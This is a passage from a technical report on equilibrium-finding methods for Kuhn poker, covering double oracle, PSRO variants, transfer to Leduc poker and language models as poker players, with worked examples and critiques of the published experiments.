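| **Gambler** | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| **Trapper** | 0 | 2 | −1 |

In the small game, Loose is the second player's best reply to Trapper, and the first player can't get more than −1 against Loose, so the pair is an equilibrium. In the full game, both players have better replies. Loose always bluffs and always calls, so the first player should switch to Catcher, which never bluffs and calls with the Queen. Trapper bluffs with every Jack and calls with every Queen, so the second player should switch to Sceptic, which also never bluffs and calls with the Queen.

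With those two added, the second player's mixture bluffs with a third of the Jacks and calls with a third of the Queens, which is the only optimal way to play that seat. The first player's mixture bets the King 2/5 of the time, bluffs with the Jack 2/15 of the time and calls with the Queen 7/15 of the time, which makes it one of Kuhn's family of optimal strategies. The run used four plans per seat, or eight of the 91 in the full game, and its last small game had 16 cells instead of 1,728. Some equilibria of Kuhn poker use only two plans per seat, so the run still used more plans than necessary.

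NashConv rose from 1/2 to 5/6 in the first round. Double oracle is not guaranteed to improve the strategies every round, and an analyst who stopped after round 1 or 2 would have had a worse pair than the arbitrary starting pair.

The equilibrium found depends on how the program breaks ties, so two correct programs can return clearly different strategies for the first player. At the start, a plan that bluffs with the Jack and bets the King ties with Gambler against Tight. In round 2, a plan that calls with the Queen and bets the King ties with Catcher against Loose. If the program picks the plan that bets the King both times, the run still takes three rounds, but the first player ends up betting the King at least three quarters of the time.

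The result can also depend on which optimal strategy the solver picks. In round 2 the first player could also have used a blend of Cautious and Trapper, because any blend with at least a quarter Trapper is optimal in the small game. If Trapper made up between a quarter and a half of the blend, Loose would already be a best response, so the second player would have found nothing new in that round.

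Double oracle can take far more rounds on other games than on Kuhn poker. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) constructs games in which the number of states grows in proportion to k and an equilibrium needs only two strategies per player, yet double oracle takes at least 2^(k−1) rounds if ties between best responses are broken unfavorably. Kuhn poker has only twelve sensible plans in total, so a run that starts from two of them and adds only sensible plans ends within ten rounds.

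### What separates the variants

Researchers have changed nearly every part of the loop, and four choices matter most when comparing their results.

One choice is how to solve the small game. Double oracle computes an exact equilibrium, usually with a linear program. PSRO variants have used replicator dynamics, α-Rank or equal weights on all the plans found so far. On Kuhn's matrix the choice makes little difference. With equal weights, the first two rounds add the same plans as in the run above, and if a tie goes to Catcher, Sceptic is added one round later than in that run.

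The quality of the best response also matters. A program can compute it exactly for Kuhn poker by working through a player's six information sets. In a large game it has to train an agent, which takes far more computation and may not find an exact best response. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) tries to save training data by computing every player's response from one shared batch of games, played with the current mixtures. This stayed close to ordinary PSRO on Kuhn poker, because the batch covers every situation and every move, but it stalled on Leduc poker.

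The payoffs in the small game can also be exact or estimated from play, with all the sampling errors that estimation brings.

Studies also measure success differently, and the results can differ greatly even for the same population. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses population exploitability, the lowest exploitability that any mixture of the available plans can achieve in the full game. It measures whether the population contains the right plans, even if the small game's solution doesn't use them well. For the run above, the two measures compare as follows, with the two players' gains added together.

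| Round | Solution of the small game | Best mixture available |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 5/6 | 13/36 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/9 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

By round 2, the second player could already play perfectly by using Tight two thirds of the time and Loose one third. The small game gave no reason to do so, because it had no opposing strategy that exploited Loose. Population exploitability can never rise when the list grows, since the old mixtures remain available. But it is harder to use in practice, because finding the best mixture means testing mixtures against every opponent in the full game, which the small game was supposed to avoid.

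### Virtual Double Oracle

Solving the small game from scratch every round wastes work, so some methods keep learning while the list grows. Online Double Oracle gives each plan a weight and, after every round of play, multiplies that weight by e^(η × payoff), where η is a learning rate. From time to time it looks for a best response, and if this is a new plan, it adds it to the list and resets all the weights to be equal.

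Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki (2026), in *Virtual Double Oracle*, argue that the reset throws away useful information. Instead, they give a new plan the weight that it would have had if it had been in the list from the beginning. They don't need to replay the earlier rounds to calculate this. A plan's total payoff over τ rounds is τ times its payoff against the opponent's average play, because payoffs are linear in the opponent's probabilities. So the weight is

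e^(ητ × payoff against the opponent's average strategy).

Suppose the second player has used Tight and Bluffer equally often for 66 rounds, and η is 1/11, the rate in the experiments. Against that mix, Cautious earns −1/6 per hand, Gambler +1/12 and Trapper +1/6. If the first player has just discovered Trapper, a reset gives each plan a third of the play, while the virtual history gives Cautious 8%, Gambler 35% and Trapper 57%.

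As τ grows, this rule puts almost all the weight on whichever plan has done best so far, so Wang and colleagues added a discount β that divides the exponent. With β = 2, the shares in the example become 17%, 36% and 47%, and as β grows, the rule approaches the equal reset. They prove that the error of the undiscounted version shrinks in proportion to √(k/T), where k is the number of plans in the larger list and T is the number of rounds, provided new plans don't get too much weight when they are added. The earlier method's guarantee has an extra factor of √(ln k). The virtual-history guarantee covers only the plans already found, so the full game may still contain a better one.

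On Kuhn poker, Wang and colleagues used exact payoffs, ten runs from random starting plans, and 200 best-response searches per player. They also tested two kinds of faulty best-response oracle. One replaced the best move at each information set with a random move 10% of the time, and the other responded to ten sampled opponents instead of the opponent's full average. The scores below are for the average of all play.

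| Method | Exact best response | Random moves | Sampled opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal reset | 0.00186 | 0.00391 | 0.00243 |
| Virtual history | 0.00182 | 0.00155 | 0.00201 |
| Virtual history, β = 2 | 0.00120 | 0.00050 | 0.00089 |
| Best plan so far, all the weight | 0.00821 | 0.00843 | 0.00866 |

Each figure is the average of the two players' gains divided by 2, the largest payoff in the game, so NashConv in chips is four times as large. The discounted version's 0.00120 is about 0.005 chips per hand, and the equal reset's 0.00186 is about 0.007.

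These differences are small, and the best-scoring discount was chosen after seeing the results. The discounted method also scored better with an oracle that makes mistakes than with a perfect one. At this level the score probably depends more on the path a run takes than on how good its best responses are.

The number of searches each method needed is more informative. Wang and colleagues also solved the small game exactly at each point to check whether the list already contained an equilibrium. It did after about 20 searches with the two virtual-history methods and about 55 with the equal reset. In a large game, each search may mean training a new agent, so 35 fewer searches would save considerable computation. They also ran plain double oracle, which reached zero exploitability on Kuhn poker and had a lower score than the weight-based methods on the five larger games as well. Its advantage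 is that it solves the small game exactly at every step, which the other methods try to avoid.

### Global PSRO

Zhang and colleagues ask which new strategy would most improve the list as a whole. They first show that for any rule that computes a mixture from only the small game's payoff table, and for any number N, there is a game with N strategies in which the rule either never reaches equilibrium or has to add every strategy first. In some of those games, a different rule can reach an equilibrium that uses S strategies within S + 2 additions, but it needs payoffs that the small game doesn't contain.

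Their method, Global PSRO, approximates this knowledge by trial. In each round it does the following:

1. It picks 16 mixtures of the existing plans. One is the equilibrium of the small game, and the rest are random.
2. It trains one neural network to respond to all 16, with the mixture as an input, which gives 16 candidate plans.
3. It estimates the population exploitability of the list with each candidate added, keeps the candidate with the lowest estimate, and also adds the best response to the resulting mixture.

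Zhang and colleagues gave each training run on Kuhn poker 600,000 simulator steps, plus 30,000 steps per strategy to estimate payoffs, and averaged four runs. Global PSRO had lower population exploitability than the alternatives on every larger game they tried. But on Kuhn poker, ordinary PSRO with an exact solution of the small game was competitive and sometimes slightly better. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to Kuhn poker's size, since the list of plans in such a small game soon covers nearly everything that matters.

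In each round of the run by hand, apart from ties, each seat had only one new plan that was a best response to some mixture of the opponent's plans. In round 1, for example, the first player's best response to a mixture of Tight and Bluffer is Gambler if Bluffer's share is below a third and Trapper if it is above, and Gambler is already in the list. Global PSRO would have computed responses to 16 different mixtures, but they would have produced the same new plan or nothing new, leaving it almost nothing to choose between.

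The amount of training is also excessive for such a small game. A hand of Kuhn poker has at most three moves, so 600,000 steps is at least 200,000 hands, yet a best response can be found with a few lines of arithmetic. That much training is reasonable if the aim is to test the same code on several games, but any remaining error comes from the training, not the difficulty of Kuhn poker.

### GEMS

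*Generative Evolutionary Meta-Solver (GEMS)* (Sharma, Trivedi and colleagues, 2025) stores neither a list of separate agents nor a payoff table. It trains a single neural network, the generator, to turn a short string of numbers into a strategy, and keeps a list of these strings. GEMS estimates how well each one does by playing sampled matches against the current mixture, then updates the mixture with a version of the multiplicative rule that also uses a prediction of the next payoff. To expand the list, it tries out a pool of new strings and keeps the one with the highest measured average plus a margin for uncertainty. It then trains the generator a little more, with a penalty for forgetting what it could already do.

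In five runs of 40 iterations on Kuhn poker, GEMS reached an exploitability of about 0.18, while the best PSRO variant it was compared with reached 0.44. That is the largest gap between methods in any of these Kuhn experiments, and it is hard to trust.

Two players who toss a coin for every move have a NashConv of 11/12, or about 0.92, and an average gain of 0.46. If the figures in the experiment are averages in chips, the best PSRO baseline played about as badly as the coin-tossers after 40 rounds of training. If they are sums, it was only a little better than Cautious against Tight, the untrained pair at the start of the run worked by hand. Either way, the baseline was still far from solving the game after 40 rounds, although PSRO with exact best responses solves it in three. The comparison probably reflects how the baselines were trained more than the limits of PSRO.

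Sharma and colleagues explain the gap differently. They argue that bluffing requires random play, and that a method that adds one fixed plan at a time may need many plans to imitate it. That may be true of bigger games, but in Kuhn poker two fixed plans per seat are enough to play an equilibrium exactly, and the run by hand found an equilibrium with four.

The paper's formal definition of exploitability counts only deviations to plans already in the list. Every round of the run worked by hand would therefore score zero, including round 1, where the players could gain 5/6 of a chip between them by switching to plans outside the list. The PSRO baselines would also score close to zero whenever they solved the small game properly. Their plotted values are not close to zero, so either the plot uses a different definition or the small games were poorly solved.

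### Solvers written by a language model

Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, used Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve to design the solver for the small game. AlphaEvolve keeps a collection of programs and repeatedly prompts a language model, here Gemini 2.5 Pro, to improve one of them. It scores each new version by the exploitability it reaches on a set of training games, then uses good versions as starting points for further changes. The training games were three-player Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, four-card Goofspiel (a bidding game) and Liar's Dice with five-sided dice. The other 14 games, including two-player and four-player Kuhn poker, were used for testing.

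Everything else, including the best responses and payoffs, was computed exactly, with no sampling noise, and each method had 100 rounds. The best response split its probability evenly between equally good moves, so ties couldn't lead to different equilibria, as they had in the run by hand.

The search produced SHOR-PSRO, which blends two ways of weighting the plans. One is a form of regret matching, and the other puts most of its weight on whichever plan currently does best. The second method's share of the blend falls from 30% to 5% over the first 75 rounds. The program also uses one version of the solver to choose training opponents and another to report results.

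On three-player Kuhn poker, SHOR-PSRO reached an exploitability below 0.001 much faster than replicator dynamics or ordinary regret matching. It ranked in the top three in all 18 games. But three-player Kuhn poker was one of the games used to develop SHOR-PSRO, and four-player Kuhn poker is very similar, so neither is a strong test of whether the solver works in general.

Li and colleagues then removed parts of the program one at a time. Without regret matching, exploitability on the test games rose about 18-fold. Removing the blend with the best plan slightly improved the test results, which suggests that the blend was tuned to the training games. Their simplified version, PM-PSRO, subtracts the average payoff of all the plans from each plan's payoff, applies regret matching to the result, and uses more steps as the list of plans grows. Its exploitability on the test games was about 13%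 lower than the original program's, using the mean of the middle half of the results.

Li and colleagues applied the same search to CFR, with 1,000 iterations per game. The resulting algorithm did much better than earlier CFR variants on three-player Kuhn poker. Its most important feature was that it left the first 500 iterations out of the average strategy, which makes sense because early play is bad. But 500 is also half the length of the runs used to score programs during the search, so a different run length might call for a different cutoff. Li and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve only once for their reported algorithms, and they don't know how much the results of another search would have differed.

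### Comparing the results

No two of these experiments report the same quantity. The settings for Kuhn poker were as follows.

| Work | Best responses | Payoffs | Length | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | exact, and two faulty versions | exact | 200 searches per player | average gain divided by 2 |
| Zhang and colleagues | trained, 600,000 steps each | estimated | equal simulator budgets | average gain of the best available mixture |
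| Sharma and colleagues | trained generator | estimated | 40 iterations | gains within the current list, by the formal definition |
| Li and colleagues | exact | exact | 100 rounds | average gain |

Round 2 of the run by hand, when the small game's solution was Trapper against Loose, shows the effect of the measure alone. The players' gains add up to 0.67 chips. Li and colleagues' measure would give 0.33, and Wang and colleagues' 0.17. For the same six plans, Zhang and colleagues' measure would give 0.06, and the formal definition in GEMS would give 0. All five numbers describe the same pair of lists, so ranking them together would wrongly suggest five different levels of skill.

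### Does a gap mean much in a solved game?

A linear program solves Kuhn poker almost instantly. Li and colleagues also tested their solvers on thousands of random matrix games, but only games with three or more players. They left out two-player zero-sum games because a linear program solves small games of this kind exactly and would beat every other solver, so the comparison would contain "no signal" about their design.

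The same objection applies even more strongly to two-player Kuhn poker because the list of plans is so short. After a few rounds the list contains an equilibrium, and later results measure only how precisely a method can weight the plans it already has. The difference between 0.0012 and 0.0019 on Wang and colleagues' scale is about 0.003 chips per hand, or a twentieth of the first player's average loss. An analyst could remove it by solving the final small game once with a linear program.

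Large gaps deserve more attention, but they usually indicate a fault. A method that still has an exploitability of 0.44 after 40 rounds has a problem in its training, its payoffs or its measurement. Kuhn poker is a good place to find out which, because the researcher can replace the trained best response with an exact one, then the estimated payoffs with exact ones, and see which change removes the error. Wang and colleagues ran a controlled version of this test with faulty oracles.

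The three-player and four-player games are a better test. No linear program solves them directly, best responses no longer give upper and lower bounds on a single value of the game, and their payoff tables grow quickly. An exploitability below 0.001 in these games shows that a method has found something close to an equilibrium, but not which one, and the equilibrium affects how much each player wins.

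## What does a result on Kuhn poker say about larger games and language models?

Researchers test methods on Kuhn poker because they hope the results will carry over to games nobody has solved. Many of them run the same test on Leduc poker, a somewhat larger game, which gives some idea of how often results do carry over.

### Leduc poker

The Leduc deck has two Jacks, two Queens and two Kings. Each player antes one chip and gets one private card. After a round of betting, the dealer turns a third card face up, and a second round of betting follows. Each round allows at most one bet and one raise. A player whose private card matches the face-up card wins. Otherwise the higher private card wins, and equal cards split the pot.

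Leduc poker has 936 information sets, compared with 12 in Kuhn poker. A player may have to act at six points in each round: at the opening, after a check, after a bet, after a check and a bet, and after a raise in either of the last two cases. With six possible private cards, the first round has 6 × 6 = 36 information sets. Five first-round betting sequences lead to the second round, where a player sees one of 30 combinations of private and face-up card, adding 5 × 6 × 30 = 900 information sets. Suits never affect the result, so merging information sets that differ only by suit leaves 288.

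Some of these situations are very rare. If both players choose their moves uniformly at random, only about one hand in 8,640 has a player holding a particular card, seeing a particular face-up card, and facing a raise after a check and a bet in both rounds. The rarest situation in Kuhn poker between the same two players comes up once in 12 hands.

### The same methods on both games

PSRO normally trains each player's best response on separate hands. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* trained both players on one shared batch of 10,000 hands per round, which halved the data needed. This version kept up with ordinary PSRO on Kuhn poker but stalled on Leduc.

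The batch contains only what the current strategies do, so a player can't learn from it what a raise would earn in a spot where nobody raised. In Kuhn poker too, if the first player uses the equilibrium that always checks, the second player never faces a bet in the batch. The experiment avoided this problem partly because its solver, projected replicator dynamics, gives every strategy on the list a minimum probability of being played. In a game with 12 information sets, that was enough to cover every move.

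The paper tried several repairs on Leduc poker:

- The player changes its strategy only where the batch has enough examples. This helped a little, even when the researchers picked the best threshold in hindsight.
- Players make a random move 10% of the time while the batch is collected. This gave moderate gains.
- Players follow the best response that is still in training half of the time. This came close to ordinary PSRO with half as many hands.
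- Players do the same, but train separately every tenth round. This matched ordinary PSRO.

Kuhn poker could not have shown which repair works, because there was almost no gap to close. The paper also proves that exploration adds an error of at most 2Rδ, where R is the payoff range and δ is the share of exploratory moves. At δ = 0.5, the setting that worked best, this bound equals the whole payoff range and so guarantees nothing. The evidence for exploration as a repair therefore comes from the experiment, not the proof.

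*Towards Learning Representations of Policies in Two-Player Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares ways to describe a strategy to a program, and its results also differed between Kuhn and Leduc poker. Wang and colleagues created hundreds of neural networks with random weights, each playing a different strategy. The simplest description of a strategy is the full table of its move probabilities, which takes 24 numbers in Kuhn poker and 2,808 in Leduc. The alternatives were vectors of 128 numbers that another network learned from records of play. Wang and colleagues then fitted a linear formula to predict winnings from each description. The scores below show how much the formula reduced the squared error compared with always guessing the average.

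| Description of the strategy | Kuhn, against a random player | Leduc, against a random player | Kuhn, any two strategies | Leduc, any two strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full table | 72% | 22% | 78% | ran out of memory |
| Vector learned by telling players apart | 71% | 28% | 47% | 9% |
| Vector learned mainly by imitating moves | 72% | 32% | 52% | 19% |

In Kuhn poker, the full table has only 24 entries and is hard to beat. In Leduc poker, the formula has to fit 2,808 coefficients from at most 1,000 strategies, so it can fit noise in the sample, and the shorter vectors do better. With many more strategies to learn from, the full table might do best again.

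A linear formula for two strategies can only score each one and add the scores. It therefore measures skill, as defined in the analysis of the payoff matrix. Skill explained 62% to 67% of the variation among pure strategies there, and the 78% for Kuhn poker is consistent with that. On Leduc poker the best description reached only 19%, so either matchups matter much more in that game or there was too little data to estimate skill.

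In *Neural Auto-Curricula*, Feng, Slumbers and colleagues (2021) replaced the solver for PSRO's small game with a neural network, and tested transfer directly by training the network on Kuhn poker and using it on Leduc poker. To train it, they made small random changes to the network, ran the whole PSRO loop with each version, and moved the network towards the versions that ended with the lowest exploitability.

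Feng and colleagues tried this with three kinds of best response. With exact best responses, the network finished slightly behind PSRO on Kuhn poker, though both were close to zero, and then beat PSRO on Leduc. It also beat PSRO on Leduc after training with best responses that contained random noise. In the third version, the best response chose the better move a fixed 75% of the time, which worked well on Kuhn poker but did not carry over to Leduc. They think the random noise helped because it gave the network varied examples, which a single small game can't provide.

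The network's only input was payoff tables, so it learned a way of choosing training opponents. Feng and colleagues suggest that this transferred from Kuhn to Leduc because both games are poker. But they also trained a second network on random artificial games and found that it did well on a payoff table of StarCraft agents, so the resemblance between the two poker games may not matter much. Testing the second network on Leduc would have helped settle this.

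### Language models as players

A language model usually hasn't practised the game, though its training text probably covers it. In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, further in several ways. In imitation training, the model learned from about 5,000 examples of solver moves with written explanations. It then practised by reinforcement learning, with rewards based either on who won the hand or on a solver's rating of each move. Each version played 100 hands against each of eight opponents, four game-playing programs and four language models. The table shows the average chips won per 100 hands.

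| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Kuhn | Leduc |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | −28.8 | −47.9 |
| Solver-rated practice only | +4.1 | −23.6 |
| Imitation, then practice rewarded by winning | +10.7 | −72.6 |
| Imitation, then solver-rated practice | +17.1 | −9.8 |

Rewarding the model for winning appeared to work on Kuhn poker but made it worse than the untrained model on Leduc. A hand of Kuhn poker has at most three moves, so the result is good evidence about each move. In Leduc, the result depends on moves over two rounds and on a face-up card that neither player controls, so it is harder to tell how much each move contributed.

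The three trained versions are hard to tell apart on Kuhn poker alone. At the usual stakes, luck moves the total over 100 hands by about 12 to 14 chips, and the average over eight opponents by 4 or 5. The improvement over the untrained model is much larger than these swings, but the gaps between neighbouring rows are not.

Dai and colleagues also read the models' reasoning on larger games. In Texas hold'em, Qwen2.5-3B correctly concluded that a ten and a three made a weak hand that it should fold, and then raised. To fix this, they let the model call a solver, and the resulting agent lost 3 chips per 100 hands to CFR+ on Leduc poker, compared with 34 for the best version without the solver. This shows that a language model can use a solver, which is a different skill from working out the strategy itself.

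*VS-Bench* ran a larger test on Kuhn poker. It showed the game as pictures to fifteen models from late 2024 and 2025, which are several generations behind the current ones. Each model played ten runs of 120 hands, half in each seat, against a fixed equilibrium player. A score of 0 means playing as well as a random player, and 100 means playing as well as an equilibrium player.

Averaged over the six deals, a random player loses 1/6 of a chip per hand in the first seat and 1/18 in the second, or 1/9 across both seats. An equilibrium player breaks even across both seats, so the scale from 0 to 100 covers 1/9 of a chip per hand.

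| Model | Score | Loss per hand, in chips |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.9 | 0.03 |
| o3 | 61.8 | 0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.3 | 0.08 |
| Random moves | 0 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4.1 | −7.1 | 0.12 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without reasoning | −23.6 | 0.14 |

Even 1,200 hands are too few to compare individual models reliably on this scale. The standard error of a model's average is between 0.034 and 0.039 chips, or 31 to 35 points, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet's lead over o3 and GPT-4.1's deficit against random play could easily be chance. Reducing the error for a single model to 5 points would take about 45,000 hands. Comparing groups works better. The six commercial models that reason before answering averaged about 40, and the six that don't averaged −14, a gap of about three standard errors.

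Some mistakes also don't affect the score. All of the first player's sensible plans earn the same against an equilibrium opponent, so only plain blunders lower the first player's score. Because this opponent never opens with a bet, the models never had to respond to one when they played second.

A researcher could measure the model's score more efficiently by asking for its move 100 times at each of the twelve information sets, which takes about as many calls as playing 1,200 hands. Calculating the score from those frequencies would give a standard error of at most about 7 points. The frequencies would also give the model's exploitability, which playing any number of hands against one fixed opponent would not reveal. This works if the model treats each hand separately, as it does when every hand starts with a fresh prompt.

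*VS-Bench* also tested how well the models predict the other player's next move, using 400 positions from games between equilibrium players. o3 was right 67% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The benchmark sets the top of the scale at 100%, which nobody could reach because the players hide their cards and randomise. If the positions occur as often as they do in play, a perfect predictor who sees one card would be right about 72% of the time. By that standard, o3 was close to the limit at predicting moves, even though it lost chips when it played.

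### How much the prompt matters

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MEMO*, measured how GPT-4o-mini's win rate changes with the text it gets before the game. GPT-4o-mini played 450 games per prompting method against Grok 4 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B.

| Text given to GPT-4o-mini | Win rate on Kuhn poker |
|---|---|
| Standard instructions | 39.1% |
| Instructions to reason step by step | 46.5% |
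| Instructions to explore several lines of reasoning | 51.7% |
| Instructions rewritten automatically, three methods | 52.2% to 55.6% |
| MEMO: rewritten instructions plus notes from earlier games | 55.6% |

Every row used the same model weights. With 450 games, the standard error is about 2.4 points, so the difference between the first and last rows is real, but the differences among the rewritten prompts are mostly noise.

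Much of the improvement may have nothing to do with poker. Xie and colleagues separately gave GPT-4o-mini notes and instructions that it had developed for other games. Text from SimpleTak, a board game with no hidden information, raised its win rate on Kuhn poker to 65%, compared with 57% for text from Kuhn poker itself. Xie and colleagues attribute such gains to general habits, like formatting moves correctly and keeping track of turns. However, GPT-4o-mini's Kuhn poker notes lowered Grok 4 Fast's win rate by 6 points.

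Tournaments between six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, used five prompts that differed only in minor wording, and the ranking changed with the prompt. Luck alone would change the ranking somewhat, so a tournament like this needs repeated runs of the same prompt for comparison.

Win rate is also a poor measure of poker skill, because it ignores the size of the pot. A player who bets or calls at every opportunity wins 61% of hands against an equilibrium player, since the opponent sometimes folds the better card. That player still loses 1/9 of a chip per hand, the same as a player who moves at random. Deciding a match on total chips after several hands would reduce this distortion but not remove it. The notes MEMO collected on Kuhn poker recommend putting pressure on the opponent by betting, which is some reason for caution.

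### Has the model already read the answer?

Textbooks, lecture notes and program libraries have repeated Kuhn's solution for decades, so a language model that plays well may have memorized it. The poor scores in *VS-Bench* show that training on the solution wasn't enough for the models of 2025 to play well, but a good score from a newer model would be hard to interpret.

Some of what a model reads is also wrong. In the rules section of their paper, Wang and colleagues tell the first player never to bet a Jack and to bet a King three times as often as a Queen. The correct bluff is with the Jack. A first player who followed this advice and always bet the King would lose an extra 1/54 of a chip per hand against an equilibrium opponent, and more against one who noticed the mistake.

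Changing the stakes would help show whether a player has memorised the correct strategy or can calculate it. With a bet of half the ante, the second player should bluff with a fifth of their Jacks and call with three fifths of their Queens. A player who had memorised "one third" for both would lose 1/12 of a chip per hand to an opponent who always bluffed with the Jack and always called with the Queen. Correct play would win 1/60 of a chip per hand against the same opponent. The rules stay just as simple and the correct answer takes one line of algebra, but far fewer texts contain it. None of the experiments above tested language models this way.

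### Playing against weak opponents

Equilibrium play, which this report has so far treated as the ideal, isn't the most profitable way to play against someone who makes mistakes. Against a player who moves at random, it wins between 1/9 and 1/6 of a chip per hand, depending on how often the first player bets the King. A best response wins 11/24, about three to four times as much.

Trying to exploit an opponent is risky because you may guess their strategy wrong. Suppose the second player plays Tight, which never bluffs and folds every Queen to a bet. A first player who plays an equilibrium strategy still loses 1/18 per hand, while one who switches to Gambler, which bluffs with every Jack, wins 1/6. But if the second player starts calling with the Queen, Gambler loses 1/3.

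An exploiter needs evidence about the opponent, and equilibrium strategies with the same expected payoff differ in how much evidence they produce. A first player who always checks never learns whether the opponent calls bets with a Queen, while one who always bets the King learns this gradually. An equilibrium opponent calls one in six of those King bets on average, so the chance of 17 in a row without a call is below 5%. It takes about 50 hands in the first seat to be dealt 17 Kings. An opponent who changes style more often than every 50 such hands is hard to exploit safely, even in a game this small.

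There are signs of the same trade-off in Leduc poker. Dai and colleagues had four small language models play 100 hands each against CFR+, which aims at equilibrium, and against DQN, a general-purpose learning program that does not. The models lost an average of 77 chips to CFR+ and 109 to DQN. Against a stronger model, GPT-4.1-mini, DQN lost 60.5 chips while CFR+ won 24. With so few hands some of this is luck, but the pattern is what we would expect if CFR+ wins less from weak players in exchange for safety against strong ones.

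Wang and colleagues used their learned vectors on Leduc poker to recognise an opponent and pick a reply from a library of 450 strategies, whereas *AlphaExploitem* trains new agents to exploit opponents. Always using the strategy with the best average record won 0.92 chips per hand. Choosing with the help of the vectors won 0.94, a difference within the noise, while the best possible choice for each opponent would have won 1.90. The vectors were good at telling players apart, picking the right one out of 500 in 58% of attempts on Leduc and 48% on Kuhn, but they didn't capture which strategy would beat each player.
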